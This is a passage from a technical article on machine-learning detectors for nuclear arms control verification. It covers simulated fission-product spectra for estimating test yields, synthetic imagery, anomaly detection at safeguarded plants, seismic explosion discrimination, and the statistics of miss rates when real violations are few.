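where k and c are known constants, S is the difference in how strongly the wall absorbs the two kinds of gamma ray, D is the decay since the test, r is the amount of the fission product (relative to plutonium) already present beforehand, Y is the yield, and m is the mass of plutonium-239.

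An inspector who knew everything else could solve this formula for the yield Y using a single ratio. But the wall, the delay, the mass m and the history of the metal may all be unknown. Using many ratios helps, because the delay and the wall affect each one differently. Fission products decay at different rates, and their gamma rays have different energies. Mass is harder to account for, because the yield enters the formula only as Y/m. A 20 kg test with 2 kg of plutonium adds as much to each ratio as a 10 kg test with 1 kg.

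XGBoost, which builds gradient-boosted trees, performed best of the six machine-learning methods that the researchers compared. A decision tree sorts each spectrum through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the niobium-95 ratio is above some value. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors. XGBoost was only slightly better than a random forest, a simpler way of combining trees. It was also slightly better than a neural network at most yields, but much better at the lowest.

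To test the models, the researchers divided the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They kept all ten noisy copies of each spectrum in the same part. Otherwise the models would have trained on near-duplicates of their test spectra, and part of their scores would have come from memorization.

Even with this split, the training and test sets contain fairly similar cases. Neighbouring yields in the simulations differ by only about 2.3 per cent, and all ten plutonium masses appear in both sets. The scores therefore measure performance on new combinations of familiar values, and the model may do somewhat worse on, say, a mass halfway between two in the training set.

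### Errors around a 10 kg limit

If a treaty allowed tests of up to 10 kg of TNT, the detector would miss 2 per cent of tests at 13 kg and wrongly flag 13 per cent of tests at 9 kg, according to simulations by de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues. These figures assume a 24-hour measurement taken one month to one year after the test, with a clearly readable plutonium peak.

Nearly all the detector's errors occur close to the limit, and the 9 kg test is closer to it (10 per cent below) than the 13 kg test (30 per cent above), so these results do not show that the detector is biased towards false alarms. With a limit of 1 kg, the detector correctly classified tests 100 g above or below it more than 95 per cent of the time. A second model, which estimates the yield itself, was off by 12.4 per cent on average, and 80 per cent of its estimates fell between 16.5 per cent too low and 19.7 per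 cent too high.

At a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent, a state that carried out eight lawful tests of 9 kg a year would face about one false alarm a year. The parties could agree to raise an alarm only at a higher estimate, perhaps 12 kg, and accept that small excesses would go unpunished. The bigger difficulty is that both percentages are averages over every simulated combination of mass, wall and delay. A real state would use one particular vessel and choose its own mass, and the model might be least accurate for that combination.

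The limit is also hypothetical, because no treaty contains it and no state has yet agreed to the visits during which the method would be used. Under the zero-yield standard, 9 kg and 13 kg are both violations, since a subcritical test can't release more than a few tens of grams. Below that level, the yield alone doesn't show whether a test was a violation, because the spectrum contains no separate trace of whether the chain reaction sustained itself. The researchers therefore argue that a yield limit might be easier to verify. Negotiators considered such limits in the 1990s, when the United States proposed 1.8 kg and Britain 45 kg.

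### How the yield model fails

The model did badly on conditions outside its training range. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on yields from 10 g to 10 kg and tested it on yields from 1 g to 100 kg. Its estimates were accurate inside the training range and badly wrong outside it. The same happened to a lesser degree when they trained on a narrow range of delays, wall thicknesses or masses and tested on a wide one. This is partly because decision trees can only return values based on their training examples, so a model trained on yields up to 10 kg will tend to estimate the yield of a 100 kg test as something near 10 kg.

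The trees also learned, in part, to recognise the simulated plutonium masses. At the higher limits, errors rose until 1.05 kg, fell until 2.4 kg and rose again at 3 kg, although one would expect them to fall steadily because the plutonium peak becomes easier to read as the mass rises. The researchers traced this pattern to the denominator of the ratios. At 0.15 kg of plutonium, every ratio is about 20 times as large as at the higher masses, so the trees could first sort spectra by mass and then apply a different rule to each group. The pattern disappeared when the researchers trained a separate model for each mass or rescaled the ratios within each mass, but inspectors could do neither unless they knew the mass.

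One remedy is to include the mass as an input, which improved the model's estimates for larger yields. Including the delay improved estimates for smaller yields, while including wall thickness made no clear difference. But if the inspectors enter a wrong figure, the model does worse than it would without one. The inspectors would most likely get the mass from the inspected state, so this remedy gives that state some influence over the result.

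The researchers discarded spectra in which the plutonium peak was unreadable, so the reported error rates also leave these out. In their analysis of the higher limits, this removed 25 per cent of the spectra at 0.15 kg of plutonium but only 2.6 per cent at 3 kg. An inspector would get no result from an unreadable spectrum, so a detector that caught every violation in the readable spectra would have a detection probability of 75 per cent for the smallest mass, unless the inspectors could return later. Waiting helps because the fission products that obscure the plutonium peak decay over the months.

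### What a simulated test set can't show

All 66 million spectra are simulated. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues used no measurements from an actual test and do not expect any to become readily available, because so little about these experiments is public. Their results show that a yield can be inferred from gamma rays if the simulator is accurate, but do not establish that it is.

Other researchers have checked the simulation's gamma-ray transport software, and the simulated detector's resolution comes from real instruments. But nobody has compared the whole chain, from compressed plutonium to recorded spectrum, with measurements from a real vessel. The ratios, for example, depend on the assumption that fission products and plutonium settle in the same places. Caesium is far more volatile than plutonium, and several of the most informative peaks come from caesium isotopes. If caesium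 condensed elsewhere in a real vessel, those ratios would shift. Neither the training spectra nor the test spectra would include that shift, so the measured error rate would stay the same even if the real one rose.

The error rates of 2 and 13 per cent are therefore probably close to the lowest to expect from this model under the stated conditions. Error rates on real measurements could be similar, but how much higher they might be is unknown.

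### A virtual reprocessing plant

An older simulation of a state diverting nuclear material from a plant shows how much can depend on a single assumption. In *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021) modelled a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. At such plants, measurement error can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Because data from real plants are expensive and scarce, they simulated 100 operating years of 6,480 hours each, with varying fuel.

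Neural networks learned to predict readings in several parts of the plant during normal operation. A further program compared these predictions with the actual readings and marked each hour as normal or abnormal, and the detector raised an alarm when enough recent hours were abnormal. The researchers used simulated diversions only to test it. They gave as one reason that it can be impossible to supply examples of every credible way to remove material. (A companion study did train on a few examples.)

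The detector beat the standard statistical test at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, given ample training data, a well-chosen threshold, no disturbances in the plant and sensors calibrated against one another. When the researchers gave each sensor its own systematic error, which is closer to current practice, the detector did worse than the standard test, and very badly in most scenarios. The standard test's performance hardly changed. The networks compare readings from different places, so if one sensor reads 1 per cent high and another 2 per cent low, the mismatch looks much like missing material. If the simulation had left out these errors, the researchers would have reported only that the detector beat the standard test.

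Other problems would arise in a real plant. No operator could supply a century of records, and detection of the subtler diversions dropped sharply with less training data. Predictions stayed poor even after a simulated disturbance, such as a leak, had ended. Shoman and colleagues expected a model trained on one plant to do badly at another of the same type, because equipment and layout differ.

Benjamin Wilson, a former IAEA inspector who co-wrote the study, called the system a promising start but thought it unlikely to come into use soon, according to *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022), a feature by PNNL, the American government laboratory where he worked. More recently, *Detection of Diversion in a Realistic Heat Pipe Microreactor* (Williams, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) applies machine learning to small reactors that companies could mass-produce and install in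 remote places, which would put more strain on inspectors.

A physical mock-up is more realistic than a simulation but less so than a working plant. *Detecting and Quantifying Diversion in an Experimental Aqueous Reprocessing Loop* describes a test loop that uses water and commercial radioactive tracers in place of nuclear material. Experimenters can divert some of the flow and record the readings from real sensors. A loop like this can't reproduce the chemistry of spent fuel, but its data contain real sensor errors that a simulation might leave out.

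### Images that look real to people

Simulated photographs that look realistic to people do not necessarily train a good detector, as Gastelum, Shead and Marshall (2022) found in *But it Looks so Real!*. This is an additional risk with photographs, because people can see the realism for themselves and may take it as evidence that the images will work. The team, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, was building a set of one million synthetic images of the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. They chose these cylinders partly because the design is unclassified and real photographs exist, so they could train models on synthetic images and test them on real ones.

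Observers often mistook the synthetic images for photographs, but training on them usually made the models less accurate on real images. In the first experiments, the images without uranium cylinders showed only empty backgrounds, and the models learned to flag anything cylindrical. Adding barrels, paint cans and propane tanks as counter-examples greatly reduced false alarms, with a smaller drop in detections. The models also often labelled people as uranium cylinders, because the synthetic scenes contained no people.

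In earlier work on images of remote manipulator arms, the same group kept the arms the same but replaced the panoramic industrial backgrounds with ordinary industrial photographs. Surprisingly, accuracy on real images fell, even though the backgrounds were random in both cases and did not indicate whether an arm was present. Plain colours and random textures lowered accuracy further.

Gastelum and colleagues blame the models more than the data, arguing that a good model should be able to recognise a cylinder in these images if a person can. They may be right that research should focus on the models, but a developer who has to field a detector gets the same errors whether the models or the data are at fault.

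Nguyen and colleagues generated satellite images of nuclear power plants from text descriptions and from layouts built in a game engine. They concluded that generating authentic-looking images is feasible, but that realism remains hard to assess when there are few real examples for comparison.

### The loss on real images

Newer models haven't closed the gap between synthetic and real images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, attributes the gap to differences in object appearance, sensors, surroundings and scene composition, and to unfamiliar objects that cause detection errors. Few published studies measure the resulting drop in performance for rare military objects seen from a satellite. The most similar studies cover military vehicles photographed at closer range, or more common objects seen from above.

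*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) gives the clearest figures for military equipment. The researchers trained a detector to find 15 classes of vehicle and tested it on 449 real images. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. The detector scored 26.6 when trained only on images rendered from 3D models, 62.9 when trained on just eight real images per class, and 83.1 when trained on 24 per class.

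For satellite images of general objects, *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation* (2025) reports a smaller drop, from 52.84 with real images to 45.67 with generated ones. In *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025), which uses satellite radar, a model trained without synthetic images found 3,537 of 3,960 platforms. Another model, trained only on 5,000 synthetic examples per class, did not work at all on real images.

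Everman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had far more success in *Aircraft detection from satellite imagery using synthetic data*. They placed 3D models of 31 aircraft types on real satellite images, and a detector trained on these composite images performed within 2 per cent of detectors trained on hand-labelled images.

| Objects and images | Synthetic training only | Real training images |
|---|---|---|
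| Military vehicles, not from satellites | 26.6 mAP | 62.9 mAP (8 per class), 83.1 (24 per class) |
| General objects, satellite photographs | 45.67 mAP | 52.84 mAP |
| Offshore platforms, satellite radar | Failed on real images | 89% of platforms found |
| Aircraft, satellite photographs | Within 2% of real training | Baseline |

The rows use different data and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Even so, the loss ranges from almost nothing to total failure. The aircraft study probably did well because only the aircraft were synthetic, while the ground, light and sensor effects were real, and because aircraft have standard shapes that are easy to model. Radar images are harder to simulate. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains that accurate radar simulators are too slow to cover the range of real conditions,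 while fast ones simplify so much that their images may not resemble real measurements.

Covert weapons sites are harder to simulate than parked aircraft, because someone has to build the 3D model and nobody knows what the next hidden enrichment plant will look like. A developer can simulate plants that inspectors have already found, with variations, but a state that wants to hide a new one has good reason to make it look different. So for undeclared sites, I expect losses nearer the bottom of this range than the aircraft result.

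Training on a mix of real and synthetic images usually works better than using synthetic images alone. In the vehicle study, an image generator was adapted using eight real images per class, and adding its output to the real images raised the score by about 8 points. The gains shrink when real images are plentiful. In the study of general satellite objects, adding three generated images for every real one raised the score by only 2 points, almost the same as adding two.

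### Choosing what to simulate and what to hold back

The yield study supports training on wide ranges of conditions. For yield, delay and wall thickness, a wide range did not reduce accuracy, while a narrow one led to serious errors whenever the true value fell outside it. A wider range than necessary did harm only for plutonium mass, and only at high yields. A developer should therefore base the ranges on what the inspected state could do rather than what it would normally do, and narrow them only on evidence that the state can't control. Simulations should also cover a wide range of harmless cases, since the uranium cylinder example shows that they need to include barrels and bystanders as well as the violation.

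Inputs based on physics are worth using where the physics is well understood. Taking the ratio of two peaks removes some unknowns before the data reach the model, and specialists can check whether the model relies on sensible isotopes. In the yield study, a classifier that used only the 45 most informative of the 82 ratios did almost as well as one that used them all, which leaves the two sides fewer inputs to argue over. However, the mass-specific branches arose from these same ratios, so a developer should also plot the errors against each condition that should not affect the result.

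Physics is much less useful for photographs, so developers have to test how much the synthetic images contribute. Berndt and colleagues have a design worth copying. They start with 420 real images of military vehicles, cut them in steps to 5 per cent, and train at each step with and without 420 synthetic images. Every model processes the same number of images during training, so a difference in accuracy on real test images comes from the mix of data, not from longer training.

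Of these choices, holding back real examples for testing reduces accuracy the most. Based on the vehicle figures, a developer with 24 real images per class who trains on eight and keeps 16 for testing loses about 20 points of accuracy. But a developer who trains on all the real examples can test only on simulated ones, which can't reveal an error in the simulator. An inspecting party would then not know whether its detector would perform like the ones for aircraft or the ones for offshore platforms.

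For very small nuclear tests, there are no measured spectra yet to hold back for testing a model. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that if even a few become available, developers could use them to adapt a model trained on simulations. I think the first few would be more valuable for testing the model, because nobody can tell how much adapting it needs until it has been tried on spectra from real debris. A state that conducts permitted subcritical tests could provide such a spectrum by letting inspectors measure one of its vessels. This would show whether caesium and plutonium settle in the same places as in the simulation.

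## Training on ordinary activity and on related events

It is much easier to record ordinary activity at a site, or lawful events that resemble a violation, than to record real violations. A developer who trains a model on these recordings doesn't have to simulate violations by guessing what they would look like. But the model must then detect violations that resemble nothing in its training data or that closely resemble ordinary activity.

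### Learning what is normal

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags departures from it. In the simulated reprocessing plant, for example, the networks learned normal readings and met diversions only in testing. The method should also suit surveillance cameras in nuclear facilities, because the same few movements recur there for years. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, mentions research on software that tracks containers in safeguards footage and identifies deviations from "patterns of life", the usual routine of a place.

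Suppose a camera overlooks a pool of spent fuel. One model finds the transport cask in each frame and joins these positions into a track. A second model learns from a year of tracks where a cask usually goes next. In this invented example, casks lifted from the pool went to a washing station 95 per cent of the time, back into the pool 4.9 per cent of the time, and straight to the exit 0.1 per cent of the time. A common way to score a movement is

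score = −ln(probability)

The three movements score 0.05, 3.0 and 6.9, so a threshold of 5 raises an alarm only when a cask goes straight to the exit. The model needed no examples of theft in training. The weak point is the first step, because the second model can only score objects that the first one tracks. Someone carrying out a small sample bottle would not get a score.

An autoencoder avoids the tracking step. It compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the frame from them. Because it is trained only on ordinary frames, it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. This method takes less engineering, but the error can rise as much when a lamp fails as when a cask is missing.

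### Counting aircraft at a base

At a military base, satellites replace the fixed camera, and the first step is usually to recognise and count objects. Companies already sell software that does this. Infostart's *Eddig csak a hírszerzésnek voltak ilyen felvételeik* (2026) relays an ABC News report that American intelligence believes Iran used AI-enhanced satellite images to target American bases in the Middle East. According to this account, software from the partly state-owned Chinese company MizarVision recognises aircraft, hardened shelters, fuel depots, radars and soldiers within minutes. This third-hand account is evidence that such tools are in use, but not that they are accurate.

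An analyst can use counts to detect anomalies after learning how much they normally vary. Suppose satellite images of a base show an average of 24 aircraft, with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 12 is then three standard deviations below average. If counts followed a normal distribution, a departure at least that large in either direction would occur on about 0.27 per cent of days. At this threshold, an inspecting party that watched 50 bases daily would get about 49 alarms a year by chance.

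Real counts vary more than this because squadrons leave for exercises and clouds sometimes cover part of the runway. A model should therefore compare each count with earlier ones from the same season and with similar visibility. Even then, a correct alarm only shows that an unusual number of aircraft was visible.

### Unusual activity and prohibited activity

Anomalies can have harmless causes. The cask that went straight to the exit, for example, may have done so because the washing station was broken. If each of the IAEA's roughly 1,300 cameras recorded one harmless anomaly a month, inspectors would face 15,600 alarms a year. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei note that most facilities under surveillance have several camera systems, so grouping alarms from the same event would reduce the number. Declarations would help more, because an operator who reports a repair in advance gives the reviewer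 an explanation to check, but most military bases make no such declarations.

A violation may also look ordinary. If someone removes fuel rods from a cask before a routine transfer, the camera records a routine transfer. A state can also imitate normal activity.

The second weakness is that the model learns to treat a violation as normal if it was already under way during training. Suppose the training year contained 1,000 lifts from the pool, and in 50 of them the operator secretly sent material straight to the exit. The model would give that movement a probability of 5 per cent and a score of 3.0, well below the threshold of 5. If the model also monitored weekly totals, it might first raise an alarm when the diversion stopped, because the totals would then differ from those in the training data.

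Developers often try to clean the training data by removing the most unusual 1 per cent or so before fitting the model. This may remove the data from a single theft, but it won't remove the data from weekly thefts, because they are not unusual in that record. Information from outside the record works better. At a new plant, inspectors can start recording the baseline after they have checked the design and measured the material. At an old plant, they can compare activity with that at similar plants, although differences in layout limit the comparison. They should also keep the original baseline, because a model retrained every month on recent footage will come to classify a slow change as normal.

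An undeclared site has no baseline period known to be free of prohibited activity. If a covert enrichment hall was running before the first satellite image, every image in the baseline contains it. Anomaly detection could pick up an extension to the hall, but the hall itself would count as normal.

### Learning from quarry blasts

Seismologists can train models on lawful events that share much of the physics of a violation. The only nuclear tests announced this century are North Korea's six, all conducted at one site between 2006 and 2017. But mines and quarries set off explosions every working day, and catalogues of past earthquakes provide many examples of events that are not explosions.

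An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which mainly produces compressional (P) waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear (S) waves. At high frequencies, the ratio of P to S amplitude is therefore usually higher for an explosion. The traditional method compares this ratio with a threshold. A neural network instead receives the whole recording, often as a spectrogram (a picture of the signal's strength at each frequency over time), and learns which features to use.

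Networks can distinguish blasts from earthquakes very well in the region where they trained. In 2019 Lisa Linville, Kristine Pankow and Timothy Draelos reported that networks trained on five years of events from the University of Utah's seismic stations matched the analysts' labels more than 98 per cent of the time. The researchers traced about 70 per cent of the disagreements to mistakes in the labels. These results cover only ordinary blasts and earthquakes in one region, so they provide little evidence of how often the networks would miss a nuclear test.

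A network trained on quarry blasts could easily learn features that nuclear tests lack. Mines usually fire a series of charges a few milliseconds apart, close to the surface and during working hours, whereas a nuclear test is a single explosion, often hundreds of metres underground. The delays between mining charges can leave regular bands in the spectrogram, and a network that relied on these bands to identify explosions might classify a single deep explosion as an earthquake.

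Large single chemical explosions are closer substitutes for nuclear tests. In 1993 the United States detonated more than a thousand tons of chemical explosive underground in Nevada, and the seismic signals closely resembled those of nearby nuclear tests. But such experiments are rare and expensive. States also conducted about 2,000 real nuclear tests in the twentieth century, but most of the recordings come from a few test sites, and many come from instruments that monitoring networks have since replaced.

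A network with only two categories, explosion and earthquake, also assigns every event to one of them. About eight minutes after North Korea's 2017 test, seismometers recorded a second event, which seismologists attributed to rock collapsing at the test site. A collapse fits neither category. A developer could add a category for collapses or have the model leave unfamiliar events unclassified, for example by using an anomaly score to identify them.

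### New regions and smaller events

Rock absorbs P and S waves differently from one region to another, so a P/S threshold that works in Utah may fail elsewhere. Suppose that in the training region explosions have a P/S ratio of about 3 and earthquakes about 1, and the detector raises an alarm above 1.7. In a new region, the rock halves the amplitude of the S waves but leaves the P waves unchanged. The ratios become 6 and 2, so a typical earthquake triggers a false alarm.

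This error is fairly easy to correct using only data from local earthquakes. If their average ratio is 2 instead of 1, the analyst can divide all ratios in that region by 2. A neural network that works on whole recordings cannot be adjusted so simply. Qingkai Kong and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network did better in new regions when it also received P/S ratios and the difference between two measures of magnitude. The yield study for very small tests used ratios of gamma-ray peaks for a similar reason.

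Smaller events are harder to classify, partly because background noise makes an explosion look more like an earthquake. The measured amplitude of each wave is typically the square root of the sum of the squares of its true amplitude and the noise. With noise of 0.2, an explosion with a P amplitude of 4 and an S amplitude of 1 has a measured P/S ratio of 3.9, close to the true ratio of 4. An explosion a tenth as large, with amplitudes of 0.4 and 0.1, has a measured ratio of only 2.0 under the same noise. An earthquake with equal P and S amplitudes has a measured ratio of 1 at any size, so the difference between explosion and earthquake ratios narrows as events get smaller.

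Researchers have disagreed about whether a tiny event near the North Korean test site on 12 May 2010 was a nuclear test. Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen argued in 2015 that it was, with a yield of a few tons. In 2017, Won-Young Kim and colleagues concluded that it was more likely an earthquake. Analysts could identify North Korea's 2017 test, which had a magnitude of about 6, without machine learning. A detector is most useful for small events, but the training labels for these events are also the least certain.

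To measure how much accuracy a model loses, a developer should hold back whole regions and the smallest events for testing, instead of choosing test events at random. A random split puts blasts from the same quarry in both the training and test sets, so the model can score well by recognising the quarry.

The same approach exists for satellite images. *Remote Sensing for Persistent Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plants* (Bostani Nezhad, Pedersen and Sørensen, 2026) combines existing methods for detecting fires, floods and structural changes, and open data from natural disasters, with new research on steam from cooling towers and the temperature of cooling-water reservoirs. Disaster data should help a model recognise that a building has changed. But the developer also has to test the model on construction, because disasters mostly destroy buildings and covert weapons work adds them.

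### Adapting a large model with few examples

In transfer learning, a developer takes a model already trained on a large general dataset and adapts it to a new task. *Vision Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the shift in satellite work from models built for one task to foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that can handle many tasks.

Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar images usually get similar numbers. Pre-training sets many millions of internal values. If the embedding has 1,000 numbers, the developer can keep those values fixed and fit a simple classifier with 1,001 new ones.

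Few-shot learning means learning a category from a handful of examples, sometimes without any further fitting. One method averages the embeddings of the examples in each category and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and five known centrifuge halls average (0.8, 0.3) while five warehouses average (0.2, 0.6). A new building at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.22 from the hall average and 0.45 from the warehouse average, so the model labels it a centrifuge hall. If all five halls stood in deserts, though, their average would partly reflect the desert terrain.

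Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, report on work at several American national laboratories. They consider foundation models powerful, but say their use for detecting nuclear weapons work is limited because the available data are too poor and too uniform, and the original training data may be biased. Los Alamos National Laboratory built a framework for testing such models on satellite images from different regions, and scored them on both their accuracy and how well their stated confidence matched it.

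In one encouraging example, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory further trained a language model on abstracts from an American energy-research archive, then taught it to sort abstracts into 60 disciplines. Anderson and colleagues report that the resulting model, NukeLM, was more accurate than models that had skipped the specialised training or received only part of it. But sorting published science by discipline is much easier than recognising a covert programme.

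An image model pre-trained on ordinary photographs labelled some spectrograms "curtains". Maps of what influenced the model on those spectrograms highlighted vertical stripes at particular frequencies, which experts had expected a good model to rely on. Anderson and colleagues use the case as a warning about interpreting such maps, since a reviewer who saw only the map would have concluded that the model had learned the right physics.

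Adapted models can also lose accuracy quickly as conditions get worse. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory added increasing noise to spectrograms, an image model's accuracy fell from 84 per cent at a noise level of 0.05 to 25 per cent at 0.25. A version with noise injected into its own calculations fell from 88 to 41 per cent over the same range. Anderson and colleagues say the technique can greatly improve robustness, but the modified version did worse at one noise level. Every percentage they give is also a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test may have used as few as 32 spectrograms. If so, the two versions differed by one spectrogram at the lowest noise level and by five at most.

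### Satellite images of nuclear and military sites

Recent published work on satellite images is mostly about finding buildings. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained an attention U-Net, a network that labels each pixel as structure or background, on an open dataset combined with images of well-known nuclear complexes. The network extracted most structures of interest from images of nuclear facilities taken from other sources, with some false positives.

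Han and colleagues measured accuracy both by pixel and by object, which is worth copying because the two can differ greatly. If a site has one hall of 9,000 square metres and nine sheds of 100 square metres each, a model that finds only the hall gets 91 per cent of the building pixels right but misses nine of the ten buildings, and any of the missed sheds might cover a tunnel entrance.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, would let an analyst ask about a site without training a separate detector for each type of object. MBZUAI's *A new vision-language model for analyzing remote sensing data* (2025) reported that existing models struggled with the variety of satellite data, including infrared, radar and images of differing sharpness. MBZUAI, IBM Research and others built a new model to handle that variety. Good answers about crops or flood damage would not establish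 that it can recognise military equipment, and general models have improved quickly since the report. Models should therefore be tested on the sites in question, not judged by the reported weakness or by published scores.

Automated detection came much sooner for some targets than for others. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons*, the announcement of a 2024 seminar, describes automated detection of ships and aircraft as long established, but AI as largely unused for insights into global security. Ships and aircraft are common and have many civilian examples, whereas nuclear weapons sites are rare. Heat may show activity at these sites that the shape of a building doesn't.

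Bias in training data matters for political as well as technical reasons. If most training images of missile bases came from two countries with dry, open terrain, a model could produce more false alarms in deserts and miss more bases in forests. An inspected state could then reasonably object that the detector is biased against it. Sara Al-Sayed, a fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, studies how bias in training data might affect the interpretation of data on strategic systems, according to the group's profile *Sara Al-Sayed*. In 2026 she published an article on machine analysis of satellite images for trustworthy arms control verification. Her research closely matches the subject of the group's *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring* (2026), an online event planned for 26 October 2026.

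### Correcting for rare examples

Even a training set that includes real violations may contain very few of them. If it has six nuclear tests among 60,000 seismic events, a model that labels every event an earthquake will be 99.99 per cent accurate but detect none of the tests. Developers commonly correct for this class imbalance by reweighting or resampling the data.

Reweighting makes each error on a rare example count for more during training. Resampling either repeats the rare examples or discards most of the common ones. Giving each of the six tests a weight of 9,999, or including 9,999 copies of each, would make them count as much as the other 59,994 events combined.

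Either correction changes what the scores mean. If an event has a true probability p of being a test, a well-fitted model trained with weight w will give it the score

score = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The weight multiplies an event's odds by w. An event with the ordinary chance of 1 in 10,000 therefore scores 0.5. An event with a 0.89 per cent chance, the share of real alarms in the earlier example of monthly satellite images, scores 0.99. Reading the 0.99 as a probability overstates the event's chance by a factor of more than 100. The developer can recover the probability by dividing the score's odds by w and converting the result back to a probability.

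In this ideal case, reweighting doesn't change the ranking of the events, so lowering the threshold would have the same effect. Real models fit imperfectly, and giving rare examples more weight can help them learn, but the evidence still comes from six tests. Copying a recording 9,999 times adds no information about tests in other rock or at other depths, and it makes the model more likely to memorise accidental features of those six tests.

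Discarding common examples is worse in one respect, because it removes real information. If the developer keeps only six earthquakes to match the six tests, the training data will probably include none of the unusual earthquakes that look like explosions, which cause the false alarms. Some methods create new rare examples by blending existing ones. They assume that a mixture of two violations is also a realistic violation, which may be false for two seismic recordings made at different depths.

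A developer who makes copies must also keep all copies of one nuclear test together, in either the training data or the test data, as the yield study did with its noisy spectra.

### Which approach suits which task

The choice depends mainly on what real data exist and whether the violation would look different from lawful activity.

| Approach | Data needed | Best suited to | Main way it fails |
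|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A long record of activity known to be lawful | Repetitive work at declared sites | Flags harmless changes; accepts violations already under way |
| Related events | Many lawful events with similar physics | Seismic monitoring | Learns features that the violation lacks |
| Adapted pre-trained model | A few real examples and varied counter-examples | Recognising visible objects and buildings | Inherits bias; learns accidental features |
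| Simulated violations | An accurate model of the physics or appearance | Well-understood signals with no real examples | Repeats the simulator's errors |

Anomaly detection is the natural starting point for cameras in a declared plant, since inspectors can verify the baseline and compare alarms with declarations. For underground tests, training on related events is the better choice, with P/S ratios as inputs and whole regions held back to evaluate the model. A search for undeclared buildings probably needs an adapted pre-trained model, because no clean record of the site exists. The evidence is weakest for this use, since the known examples come from sites that have been found.

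Developers can also combine approaches. A pre-trained model could recognise casks, an anomaly detector could score their movements, and simulated diversions could test the combined system. But the anomaly detector cannot score a cask that the first model fails to recognise, so developers have to measure the detection probability of the whole system.

None of these approaches transfers easily to biological weapons, because lawful and prohibited work can look the same. There may be no anomaly to detect, and a model trained on vaccine production, the most closely related lawful activity, would only learn to recognise equipment such as fermenters, which weapons production can also use.

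## Measuring the miss rate with few real violations

The inspecting party needs to know how often a detector will miss a real violation. Harmless cases are plentiful, so the false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure. The miss rate is much harder to measure because there are few real violations and each provides only one trial, so a detector that has caught all of them may have done so by luck.

### What a record without misses can establish

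Let m be the true miss rate. If the trials are independent, a detector has a chance of (1 − m)^n of catching all n violations. For 95 per cent confidence, a tester finds the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect record 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A seismic detector that raised an alarm on all six of North Korea's nuclear tests could still have a miss rate as high as 39 per cent, since a detector with that miss rate would catch all six about one time in twenty. If it had missed one of the six, its miss rate could be as high as 58 per cent by the same standard.

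| To show a miss rate of at most | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A small test can still be useful if the required detection probability is modest. Five successes would show a detection probability of at least 50 per cent, which can be enough for deterrence. A government that wants near-certain detection would need hundreds of successes.

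These numbers assume that the trials are independent and that future violations resemble past ones. North Korea held all six tests at one site, so the signals passed through similar rock to the stations each time. In the worst case the six tests count as a single trial, for which the bound on the miss rate is 95 per cent. Known violations are also probably easier to detect than hidden ones, since somebody discovered them, and no formula corrects for that difference.

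### Why simulated violations don't remove the limit

If a detector caught all 3,000 violations that a developer had simulated, its miss rate would be at most 0.1 per cent, but only for violations like the simulated ones. If a quarter of real violations had some feature that the simulator lacked, and the detector missed all of those, its real miss rate would be at least 25 per cent. The simulated violations could not reveal this flaw because none of them would have the feature, but a test on six real violations would reveal it 82 per cent of the time.

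The number of simulated cases can also exaggerate how much a test covers. In the yield study, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues calculated the error rate at each yield from 13,200 spectra, which were ten noisy copies of each of 1,320 combinations of delay, wall thickness, plutonium mass and shape.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a detector misses simulated violations under thick cloud, it will probably miss real ones under thick cloud too, and the developer can measure how quickly the miss rate rises as conditions get worse.

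### Copies in the training and test sets

A detector can score well on a test by memorising images that appear in both the training and test data. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023), in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, examined three public datasets for training models to outline buildings. In one of them, the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, 56,368 of the 60,317 validation images (93 per cent) were also in the training set. Many published models had used that dataset. The other two had almost no overlap.

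To check for copies, the researchers used a program that shrinks each image, keeps only its coarse pattern of light and dark, and turns that pattern into 64 yes-or-no values, called a perceptual hash. Two images with identical values are probably copies. The researchers also hashed rotated and mirrored versions, at about 4 milliseconds per image. The method sometimes matches featureless pictures of water or grass from different places. It would probably miss two photographs of the same building taken a week apart, the kind of near-copy a verification dataset is most likely to contain.

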